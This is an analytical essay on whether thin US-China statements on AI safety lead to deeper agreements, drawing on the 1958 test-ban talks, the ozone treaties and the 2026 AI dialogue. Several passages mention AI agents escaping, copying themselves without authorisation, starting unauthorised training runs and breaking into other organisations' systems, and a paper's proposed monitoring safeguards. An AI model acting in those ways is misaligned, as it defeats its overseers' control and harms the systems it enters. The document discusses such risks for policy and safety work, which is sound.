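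The inequality from earlier, *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, helps to separate disagreement about the danger from disagreement about how much each side would lose by slowing down. Suppose an American and a Chinese official both put the probability of losing control at 10% and both think a joint slowdown would remove a tenth of the risk. The slowdown would then be worth up to 1% of *L* to each of them. If the leader would lose 0.5% of *L* by slowing down, and the follower 2% because it would also lose its chance to catch up, the American accepts and the Chinese official refuses. We therefore can't infer from their different decisions that they disagree about the danger. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia says that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms because of the effort it has put into narrowing the gap.

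American views on a slowdown were just as divided. Trump dismissed the extinction warnings as a "hoax" and said that whoever wins AI wins. When AI Impacts asked researchers in its survey which global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9% in a year.

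Opinion may have changed since then. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and almost 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development, probably in the same poll. But 103 people are too few for confident comparisons with the earlier survey, and the questions were different.

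### Does China think the dangerous stage is far off?

Chan explains the quarrel without assuming bad faith. The leading American companies concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and their leaders fear that progress could soon become too fast for people to control. Chinese companies work on it too, but with less computing power and slower progress, so they believe the critical moment is still a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree, and they focus on supply chains and the wider use of AI. Since Chinese companies don't expect a crisis soon, they see little reason to slow down and would rather use the time to catch up.

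If Chan is right, the two sides could agree about how dangerous such systems would be and still disagree about a slowdown. Let *h* be the probability that the dangerous stage begins during the years in which a slowdown would apply, and let *p* now be the probability of losing control if it does. The slowdown is worthwhile when

*h* × *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

An American executive who puts *h* at 50% and *p* at 20% multiplies them to get 10%. A Chinese official with the same *p* but an *h* of 5% gets 1%, so he would pay a tenth as much for the same measure. Joint statements about how dangerous uncontrolled AI would be do not address this disagreement.

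Chan describes officials and company founders, and his description does not fit some Chinese scientists. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed both the call to prohibit superintelligence and the London statement, which includes a one-year forecast about cyberattacks. That forecast is about misuse, so someone could accept it and still think self-improving AI is decades away. Zeng thought in January 2026 that developers should slow down slightly. Huang Tiejun, who prefers stronger defences, and Zhang Peng of Z.ai, who expected AI to surpass people only in some respects by 2030, are closer to the view Chan describes.

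The companies have also begun to talk about AI that improves itself. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The writer suspects that Chinese companies now expect AI to match people but do not take seriously the prospect of AI that far surpasses them. This would be a more precise version of Chan's argument, but it is one observer's impression.

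Official language in China is changing too. Chan himself notes that Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" in July, and that a senior cybersecurity official later warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American break-ins. In November 2026, two months after Chan's article, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs notes that the journal did not call for a slowdown, that some readers take the article as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, and that the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

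Chan's contrast is sharpest between Chinese officials and a handful of American companies. It is much weaker between Chinese officials and Western researchers in general, many of whom also think the dangerous stage is distant. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the difference. In the Cybernews poll, 26% of researchers said that AI capable of recursive self-improvement already exists, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% said it would never exist. A majority thought that human-level general AI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

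### How much of the gap runs between the two sides

A simple calculation shows why a visible difference between two countries can explain so little of the disagreement among their experts. Take any yes-or-no question and let *P* be the share of all experts who answer yes, *c* the share who are Chinese, and *a* and *b* the shares who answer yes among the Chinese and among everyone else. Statisticians measure the total variation as *P*(1 − *P*). The part that comes from the difference between the groups is

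*c*(1 − *c*)(*a* − *b*)².

In the AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents (*P*) gave a probability of 10% or more. Suppose again that a fifth of the respondents were Chinese, and that 30% of them gave such a probability, against 56% of the others. That 26-point gap is large, but it would account for only about 4% of the variation in answers. Even if no Chinese respondent had given 10% or more, the difference between the groups would account for about a quarter of the variation.

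Scientists probably disagree about the likelihood of loss of control more within China and within the West than between the two. The evidence is much better for the West than for China, where scientists who speak through state newspapers may hold back views that officials dislike. Western scientists who work for companies may also hold back, because of their employers and the shares they own.

Experts on both sides are divided, however, over pausing AI development. Governments and companies have stakes that individual researchers do not. Chinese firms are behind and lack the best chips, and the proposed pause would have kept them behind. Chinese and Western governments and companies therefore disagree about how much they would lose by slowing down, and also about how soon the danger will arrive. A joint statement that says only that AI may escape control addresses neither question.

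The two sides' main difference on binding evaluations is what they test. China forbids releasing models that fail content tests, while American companies voluntarily test for dangerous capabilities and the EU has its own rules. The West is also divided on whether evaluations should be compulsory, with a European regulator closer to Beijing than to the Trump administration. Sun and Zhou Bo, another Tsinghua researcher, make a narrower proposal that avoids the dispute over content. They want the two governments to agree on which AI incidents require notification. The governments would have to settle the same question for the incident channel described in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

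## Two earlier agreements between rivals: nuclear test detection and ozone

Two earlier agreements between rival powers seem to contradict the critics. In 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc scientists described a system for detecting nuclear tests, down to the number of stations, but the complete test ban it was meant to support did not follow. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that required no cuts, and two years later many of them agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals damaging it. If vagueness were the whole problem, we would expect the detailed 1958 text to have led to a ban and the 1985 convention not to have led to cuts.

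### A precise agreement in Geneva

By the mid-1950s fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests had alarmed the public, and both superpowers were discussing a ban. The United States wanted a working control system before any ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of scientists and called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that the Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow the talks, but the Americans meant that the talks would show whether a treaty was possible.

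The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Its members soon agreed that they could detect explosions in the air and the oceans. Underground explosions were much harder, because only the seismic waves travel far and earthquakes produce them too. The accepted way to tell the two apart was to check which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while an earthquake should make it first move down at some of them. The scientists had data from only one contained underground nuclear test, the American Rainier shot of 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons.

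The number of stations depended on how small an explosion the system had to identify. The Soviet delegation, under the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, proposed 100 to 110. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton events would take about 650. Both sides then accepted a compromise from William Penney, the head of the British delegation. His system would identify about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, leaving 20 to 100 suspicious events a year unexplained. It needed 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships.

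The Soviet scientists conceded a good deal to reach agreement. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account in the CIA's files, lists three political concessions: flights to collect air samples with foreign observers on board, 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet soil with at least 30 people in each, and the principle of inspection. Many of the Americans had arrived suspecting that the Soviets wanted to stop Western tests while testing in secret themselves. According to Scoville, every Western representative with whom the subject came up had changed his mind by the end. So the talks did build trust, at least among the participants.

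### What the experts left to the diplomats

The Western scientists refused to discuss who would staff the posts or which countries would get the first ones, because they considered these political questions. Inspections were harder to avoid, because when the instruments could not explain an event, somebody would have to visit the site and perhaps drill hundreds of feet for radioactive material. The West wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically. The Soviets wanted the control commission to decide each case, with each member holding a veto.

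Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, quote the experts' agreed sentence: the control organ "can send an inspection group to the site of this event". It fails the signing test on the question that mattered most. The word "can" leaves open who decides, so someone who thought every unexplained event required a visit could sign it, and so could someone who wanted to block every visit. The American delegation read it as closer to a mandate than the Soviet delegation did.

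The choice of five kilotons was also political, because it determined how large a secret test might escape notice, and only governments could decide how much cheating to risk. Jacobson and Stein report that the American chairman, James Fisk, tried desperately to learn from Washington whether Penney's system was an acceptable risk, and got no answer. Fisk had also suggested that the report describe all three systems with the strengths and limits of each, but Fedorov would accept only a report with one. The experts did mention limitations, but their communiqué announced that a "workable and effective control system" was feasible, and most readers probably noticed little else. The geneticists Beatty describes had left the public with a similar impression two years earlier.

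The experts were precise about equipment but vague about inspection. A precise detail like the 170 stations can make an agreement look deeper than it is, because readers take it as a sign that the two sides have settled the matter.

### Two readings of the same earthquakes

Diplomats began negotiating on 31 October 1958 and adopted four articles of a treaty before Christmas. That October the United States also carried out more underground tests in Nevada. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* reports that, after the discouraging new data, American seismologists thought the experts' claims about five kilotons "apply more nearly to about 20 KT". Officials were already listing a ban on atmospheric tests alone as a fallback.

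The Americans gave the data to the Soviets on 5 January 1959 without proposing what to do about them. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, answered that political talks needed a fixed basis and that the control organisation could deal with new findings once it existed. His objection was reasonable, since there could always be another new result. But the Americans could hardly sign a treaty that relied on a system they no longer believed in. The experts had set out no procedure for revising their conclusions, so the two sides argued over whether new evidence could be raised at all.

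Scientists from both sides met again in November and December. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how they drew different lines through the same few explosions. If *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *M* the seismic magnitude, the Americans proposed

*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

and the Soviets, who excluded some of the data and recalculated other values, proposed

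*M* = 4.2 + (2/3) log *Y*.

At 20 kilotons the formulas nearly agree, with magnitudes of 4.95 and 5.07, but at one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so this gap led to very different estimates of how many earthquakes a year would be stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000, and the Soviets eventually estimated 3,000. The experts of 1958 had estimated 10,000.

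Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was desirable. He found no evidence in the records that either side was arguing in bad faith. One dispute suggests that some of them accepted evidence that went against their own hopes. A new American theory held that a bomb in a large underground cavity would produce a seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, had argued in a 1958 paper that this kind of concealment could not work, but in 1959 he defended the theory alongside Albert Latter, who opposed a ban.

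The evidence that AI researchers disagree more within countries than between them offers limited reassurance, because the seismologists might also have looked like an international community with mixed opinions until their governments had a stake in the answer.

### The inspection quota

The two governments then began to bargain over how many inspections to allow each year. In 1961 the Americans wanted twenty on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered three. Better seismology should have made agreement easier. American scientists had estimated that 60 to 100 unexplained seismic events a year in the Soviet Union would exceed magnitude 4.75, the threshold they proposed for the treaty. In 1962 they lowered the estimate to between 10 and 15.

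Suppose a state hides one test among *N* unexplained earthquakes, and inspectors pick *k* of these *N* + 1 events at random. The chance that they pick the test is *k*/(*N* + 1), which is about 20% for twenty inspections among 100 earthquakes and 19% for three among 15. For tests above the threshold, the three inspections the Soviets offered had therefore become about as effective as the twenty the Americans demanded had been under the most pessimistic of the old estimates.

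But in 1962 the Western powers also dropped the threshold, so that the treaty would cover tests of every size. Smaller earthquakes then counted again among the events that might be tests, 50 to 75 in all by the American estimate. If a secret test were hidden among 75 earthquakes, three inspections chosen at random would have only a 4% chance of reaching it. Real inspectors would not choose at random, and they might also visit the right place and find nothing. The calculation still shows why a better estimate did not settle how many inspections were enough. That depended on what the treaty covered and how much risk each government would accept.

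By early 1963 the Americans were asking for eight to ten on-site inspections a year and the Soviets were offering two or three. The Soviets objected to foreign inspectors as such, whom they suspected of spying. In the United States, President Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve a complete ban, and opponents said the Soviet terms amounted to a ban without policing. In July the two governments and Britain gave up on banning underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and did not mention verification, because each side could watch those environments with its own instruments.

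Richards and Zavales conclude that the pessimists of 1959 were badly wrong. An Air Force seismologist, Carl Romney, had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. If governments had built the 1958 network, it would have performed far better than its designers expected. The mistaken estimates helped keep underground tests legal, but nobody could have known they were wrong from one explosion, or from the handful that followed.

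### The ozone treaties: a vague start

The ozone dispute began in 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light.

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. It committed them to research, to sharing information and to "appropriate measures" against harm. CFCs appear only in an annex, in a list of substances to study. The convention required no cuts, and was as empty on that point as any joint document on AI, because the two sides each wanted the measure that would cost them least. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had already restricted CFCs in spray cans and wanted everyone to do the same. The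 European Community already had a limit on production capacity, set higher than what it was producing, and wanted that instead.

The diplomats acknowledged that they had not settled this, and passed a separate resolution calling for talks on a binding protocol, if possible by 1987. In September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to cut their consumption of the main CFCs to half the 1986 level by the end of the century, and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals in fire extinguishers. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years. Parties also had to restrict trade in these substances with countries that did not join.

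### How much credit the Vienna Convention deserves

Three other things happened between 1985 and 1987, and each of them might have produced the protocol without much help from the convention.

In 1986, about 150 scientists working under the World Meteorological Organization, NASA, the UN Environment Programme and other bodies completed a joint assessment of what researchers knew about the ozone layer. Modellers from several countries met at Würzburg in April 1987 to compare what different sets of controls would do. Negotiators who disagreed about cuts could then at least start from similar projections. The Geneva seismologists had no such exercise, since one government produced the new data and presented them to the other. However, work on the ozone assessment had begun before the convention existed.

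In May 1985, two months after the Vienna meeting, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40% in a decade. This "ozone hole" raised public concern before the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, but the negotiators largely set it aside because scientists still disagreed about its cause and existing models had not predicted it. Research flights over Antarctica that August and September produced the strongest evidence that chlorine was the cause, but the results came out after the signing, and the hole's clearest effect on the rules came later.

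Industry's position changed too. In 1986 Du Pont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it could support international limits. American companies faced the prospect of stricter rules at home, and a treaty would also bind their European competitors. Du Pont also thought it could develop substitutes within several years if regulation created a market for them. In the inequality *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, the cost *C* was falling for the people who would have to pay it, while the evidence was raising *p*. European producers were slower to accept limits, and the 50% cut was a compromise between them and the Americans, who had wanted much more.

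The Vienna Convention provided a place to meet, a small secretariat and a deadline, so governments that wanted to respond to the ozone hole did not need to spend two years arguing about who should attend. But the convention was not the reason British scientists went to Antarctica or Du Pont changed its mind. Vienna does not prove that vague agreements lead to strict ones, because the strict agreement that followed also depended on what the scientists and Du Pont did.

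The Montreal Protocol is a better example of an agreement that became stricter through its own rules. It required the parties to review the controls at least every four years against new science, and let them tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone. In 1988 an international panel attributed losses of ozone to CFCs, and Du Pont said it would stop making them. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end production of CFCs in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. They also created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, which mattered to China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

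### Why good compliance can be bad news

Two cases can't show how often agreements deepen, and CFCs were never as important to any government as nuclear weapons. Researchers have therefore looked at larger numbers of treaties. Many researchers noticed that states nearly always do what their treaties require, and that punishment plays little part. They concluded that future cooperation would need better management, such as more transparency and technical help, rather than more enforcement.

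Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept the observation but reject the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and finds about the same number. But an orchestra with less time to rehearse may choose easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, so a record of compliance may only mean that they avoided the difficult ones.

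They call the missing variable *depth*, and measure it by how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A promise to do what one would have done anyway has zero depth and perfect compliance. The Limited Test Ban Treaty made a real difference to fallout by moving the signatories' tests underground, but it was shallow as a limit on weapons development. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, about one a week, and conclude that the treaty did not constrain the superpowers' weapons development.

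Downs and colleagues also explain why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Suppose that breaking a treaty brings a state a one-time gain *G*, after which the others suspend cooperation for *T* periods, each of which costs the violator *B*. If a loss one period later counts for a fraction *d* of the same loss now, the treaty holds only if

*G* ≤ *B* × (*d* + *d*² + … + *d*^*T*).

With *d* at 0.95, the value they use, two periods of punishment can deter a temptation of up to about 1.85 times *B*, and permanent punishment can deter one of up to 19 times *B*. But *G* grows faster than *B* as a treaty demands more. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a threat of two periods of punishment, and no threat of this kind, however long the punishment, can sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

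This is a model of trade, and the exact figures depend on its assumptions. Data from environmental agreements point the same way. Treaties that require larger changes in behaviour also tend to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74 in one set. That does not prove that enforcement made the larger changes possible, because governments that take a problem seriously may want both. But it fits Montreal, which combined real cuts with trade restrictions, and Vienna, which had neither.

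### Does wide participation make agreements shallow?

If the least willing participant sets the terms, then adding participants should weaken an agreement. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three authors, builds on this idea and argues that a group can cooperate more deeply if it starts with the most committed states and admits others later. The Montreal Protocol grew roughly this way, from 24 countries and the European Community at the signing to nearly every country in the world.

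Thomas Bernauer, Anna Kalbhenn, Vally Koubi and Gabriele Spilker tested the trade-off on more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is There a "Depth Versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (2013). They split depth into several features because a treaty can be strict in one respect and loose in another. More specific obligations reduced participation. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement did not, and promises of assistance increased it considerably. Governments can therefore make up for some of the participation lost to specific obligations by offering help, as they did for poorer countries in London.

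This study has the same selection problem. Negotiators rarely include monitoring that they know an important country will refuse, so treaties with monitoring may be the ones where nobody objected to it. The Soviet Union objected in 1963, and the negotiators left monitoring out. Countries also seldom fear that inspectors under environmental treaties are spies, so these treaties are an imperfect guide to agreements about weapons or the most advanced AI models.

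### When thin agreements deepened

The ozone agreements deepened when the parties had a date to revisit the dispute and a rule for revising what they had agreed. The Geneva experts left the diplomats with neither, so the Soviets defended the 1958 report as a settled bargain while the Americans attacked its science as outdated. The ozone scientists also worked together to estimate the likely effects of different cuts before the final bargaining, which probably helped. The seismologists, by contrast, re-examined their data after their governments had taken positions, and each delegation found support for its own side.

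Agreeing also has to become less burdensome for the parties that must give something up, and joint science alone will not do that. The prospect of substitutes reduced the burden on CFC producers, and money reduced it for some developing countries. Nothing comparable happened in the test ban talks. Better seismometers reduced the number of inspections the West needed, but the Soviets still saw even a single foreign inspector as a possible spy.

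Finally, the parties must be able to check for violations and punish them in ways they can all accept. Governments could restrict trade in CFCs at their own borders, without inspecting another country's factories. A ban on underground tests depended on access to Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow very little. The negotiators therefore limited their treaty to tests that each side could detect from outside.

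## Whether thin agreement has built trust

The seismologists who met in Geneva in 1958 went home trusting one another more, but their governments still failed to agree on a complete test ban. Supporters of the joint documents on AI hope that trust among a few dozen scientists will spread to companies and ministries. In their 2023 guide to organising such meetings, Guest and colleagues expected dialogues to spread concern about AI safety among influential people and help countries move towards deeper cooperation. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the guide, also co-founded the organisation that runs IDAIS, so the guide is a fair record of what the organisers hoped for.

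### What a signature can do for trust

A country that joins a slowdown takes the risk that the other side will cheat. Let *t* be the probability that the other side keeps its word, *V* the value of the deal if both keep it, and *X* the loss from keeping it while the other cheats. Joining makes sense when *t* × *V* is greater than (1 − *t*) × *X*, which means

*t* > *X* / (*V* + *X*).

If being cheated costs twice what the deal is worth, *t* has to be above two-thirds.

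A signature raises *t* only if a partner who intends to cheat is less likely to sign than an honest one, and almost anyone will sign a thin text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest partner always signs and a dishonest one signs 95% of the time. If *t* starts at 20%, one signature should raise it to about 21% and ten should raise it to about 29%, assuming each signature is an independent decision. Now suppose the partner reports an embarrassing accident, which an honest partner would do 60% of the time and a dishonest one 20%. That one report would raise *t* from 20% to 43%.

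So the text itself can't do much, and any real gain in trust has to come from what happens around it. The same goes for the harm. Each route, if it were working, should leave some trace:

| Route | What it would leave behind |
|---|---|
| Repeated contact | The same people return, and new ones join them from both sides |
| Shared vocabulary | The same terms appear in both countries' own rules |
| Joint work | Tests, papers or safety frameworks with authors from both sides |
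| A channel to officials | Governments adopt something specific from the scientists, or bring them into the talks |
| False reassurance | Officials cite agreement among experts as a reason to worry less |
| Cover for inaction | Governments point to dialogue when they refuse binding rules |
| A substitute for harder talks | Statements multiply while negotiations stall |

Some of these traces would be hard to find. Guest and colleagues expected much of the influence to come from participants talking privately to their own institutions. That is plausible, but it makes the supporters' claim hard to disprove.

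### The people who came back

The leading scientists have stayed involved. All four conveners of the Oxford dialogue signed the London statement two and a half years later, and three of them also worked on the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio now also co-chairs a 40-member scientific panel at the UN. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, describes the panel's first report.

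Some newcomers arrived through their research, such as Pan Xudong, who joined after his team at Fudan University had tested models for self-replication.

Organisers have to choose between inviting the same people back and inviting new ones. If the same twenty people attend five meetings, 190 pairs meet five times each, whereas if all twenty are new each time, 950 pairs meet once. Guest and colleagues saw value in both and recommended a balance. IDAIS has roughly a small permanent core with a changing outer circle, which seems a sensible compromise. But the core consists of people who were already worried about AI risk in 2023, so their continued attendance is not much evidence that participants came to trust each other.

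Chinese institutions supplied a much larger share of the signers in Beijing than at Oxford, though the location must have helped. There is less evidence that they do more of the writing. The same person from Concordia AI was in the writing group for both full editions of the International AI Safety Report, and no Chinese company reviewed the second.

Guest and colleagues also warned that contact can destroy trust when a participant says one thing at the table and their employer then does another. Their remedy is to make sure everyone understands how little influence some participants have at home. That can excuse a professor or a junior researcher more easily than a chief executive. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, signed the Beijing red line on self-improvement, and his company now wants a "fully self-training" model. The phrase may mean less than it seems to, and people might still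 approve every step, but a Western colleague who signed with him would want to ask whether they will.

The guide's warning about government ties is more specific to this case. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to be closer to their government than American ones, as Soviet scientists were at the Pugwash conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear arms. Such ties may limit what participants can say, but they also make their words more informative, because a scientist close to the State Council who signs a statement has probably judged that officials will tolerate it.

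### Shared words and shared work

The best evidence that the joint documents have had an effect is the spread of their vocabulary. Participants at a July 2026 meeting, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, said that the International AI Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law and drive further work on tracking those risks. They also said that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw partly on the report. If they are right, a document with Chinese and Western contributors has shaped rules in both China and California.

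The evidence is second-hand, since the meeting's rules hide who made each remark and the summary names no Chinese statute. Two regulators can also both have a category called "misuse" and put different things in it. The Chinese benchmark, for example, groups hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography. Shared category names are still useful, because officials who compare incidents need to know which of the other side's categories to check.

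Guest and colleagues thought that writing a glossary together might be useful in itself, and cited a study that found this had helped American and Chinese experts cooperate on nuclear security. Chinese scholars have taken up the idea too. The programme for a discussion at CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for security studies, includes the question "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?" followed by a segment on shared terminology.

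The two governments have made the vocabulary more confusing. According to the White House, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry kept "AI" in its own account. The people who signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence meant a machine that outperforms everyone at nearly everything, but the White House now uses the word for any AI. An American official reading a scientific paper about superintelligence, or a Chinese official reading an American fact sheet, could easily mistake the subject.

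There is some joint technical work, but not much. The clearest case is *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, whose authors include Pan and Heide. It starts from the Beijing red line on self-improvement, acknowledges that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful human approval, and proposes four safeguards for companies whose AI agents do much of their AI research. One is a set of tools to catch agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. This fits what defenders of thin agreement predict, since scientists signed a vague line and some of the people around the series then tried to make it workable. However, the safeguards apply when agents "significantly" automate development, and the paper sets no numerical threshold for that.

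The other examples are weaker. The 2025 risk framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is the work of two Chinese organisations, and the similar test results that Jack Clark noticed came from two separate exercises. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool resources for evaluating models, according to Tanner and colleagues. The invitation shows willingness on one side. None of these is a test that a Chinese and an American laboratory designed and ran together after both had promised to accept the result. Such a test would resemble the embarrassing report in the earlier calculation, because each side would risk learning and revealing something it would rather hide.

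### What the governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that they then went more than two years without another official dialogue while incidents multiplied. Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was a protocol on best practices to stop "non-state actors" from getting hold of powerful models.

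The two sides held the first round of AI talks in September, during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade talks, led it. A few days later the presidents formally established a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

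Those omissions matter more for a hotline than for a declaration. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on what might happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thinks it unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. If the two governments had defined which incidents to report, the one whose agents had escaped would know that it had to call. Without a definition, it might be unsure whether to report and stay silent, hoping that nobody noticed, and its silence would look like guilt even if it had not ordered an attack.

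Bessent went a little further on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to prepared remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the subject of the contested question about evaluations, but it still fails the signing test because officials can compare methods without agreeing that a bad result should stop a release. Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next topic worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system.

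The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent said on television that the two had agreed on a narrower point, that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

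No written statement from the meeting included this understanding, VOA reports. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Czech for "An algorithm must not decide over life and death"). The report also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Bessent himself referred both to "any military decisions" and to major operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

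The analyst Kitsch Liao told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. A person who approves each recommendation within seconds would satisfy Bessent's wording. The IDAIS statements look rather exact by comparison, and their signers at least published the text.

Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of the guardrails or when negotiations would begin. The announcement is still a change from September, when Trump was reluctant to add guardrails.

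The most useful evidence would come from the next round of the dialogue. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported on 21 November that the two sides had scheduled it for 27 November and were using the trade talks to prepare for it. There is no confirmed report that it took place. So far, the dialogue amounts to an agreement to meet and one round of conversation.

### Whether the scientists had anything to do with it

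The timing suggests these talks would have happened without the joint documents. Eight of the documents appeared between the Geneva talks and Trump's visit to Beijing, and none led the two governments to resume talks. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* credits Mythos, an Anthropic model that made observers revise their estimates of what AI could do. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* raises the same possibility. The London statement on AI-enabled attacks also came out in the month before the visit, so timing can't rule it out. But it was a response to the same advances in hacking ability that officials were responding to, which would explain why the statement and the talks came so close together.

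Other factors also help explain why the talks went ahead. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, which gave both governments a concrete accident to discuss. Two senior officials were already meeting for trade negotiations, which provided a working channel. American confidence may have helped too. Kyle Chan told AFP that Trump's belief in an American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve such discussions, and Bessent said in May that the Chinese were substantially behind. If the talks depend on that lead, the American side may lose interest should China catch up, just when the talks matter most.

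Bessent's reported explanations do not mention scientists. This is only weak evidence that scientists made no difference, because officials seldom thank outsiders. If officials publicly thanked scientists 20% of the time when they had made a difference and 2% of the time when they had not, this omission should lower a 50% estimate that scientists made a difference to only about 45%.

The 2024 Geneva talks are a better test of whether access to officials amounts to influence. The IDAIS scientists had presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials only two months earlier, yet the Carnegie Endowment reports that the two delegations arrived expecting different conversations. Two months is a short time, and ministries choose their own delegations, but a channel to officials is supposed to prevent that sort of misunderstanding.

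Specialists in foreign affairs may deserve more of the credit. AI Safety in China reports that in January 2026 Zhao Hai, who studies international politics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos for official talks on AI to resume. Its editors think views like his help shape the debate inside China, though they do not represent government policy. Xiao, also a foreign affairs specialist, made a similar case at Tsinghua. Such specialists may also know better than a computer scientist which proposals a ministry can use.

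The joint documents' most likely contribution was to make a few terms and demands familiar, which gave officials who had decided to talk for other reasons something to discuss. Incident reporting and testing before release both appear in the IDAIS statements, but many other people asked for them too, and the press compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" rather than to anything scientists had written. Convincing proof of the documents' influence would be a match too specific to be a coincidence, such as a government definition of an incident that includes a model copying itself without authorisation.

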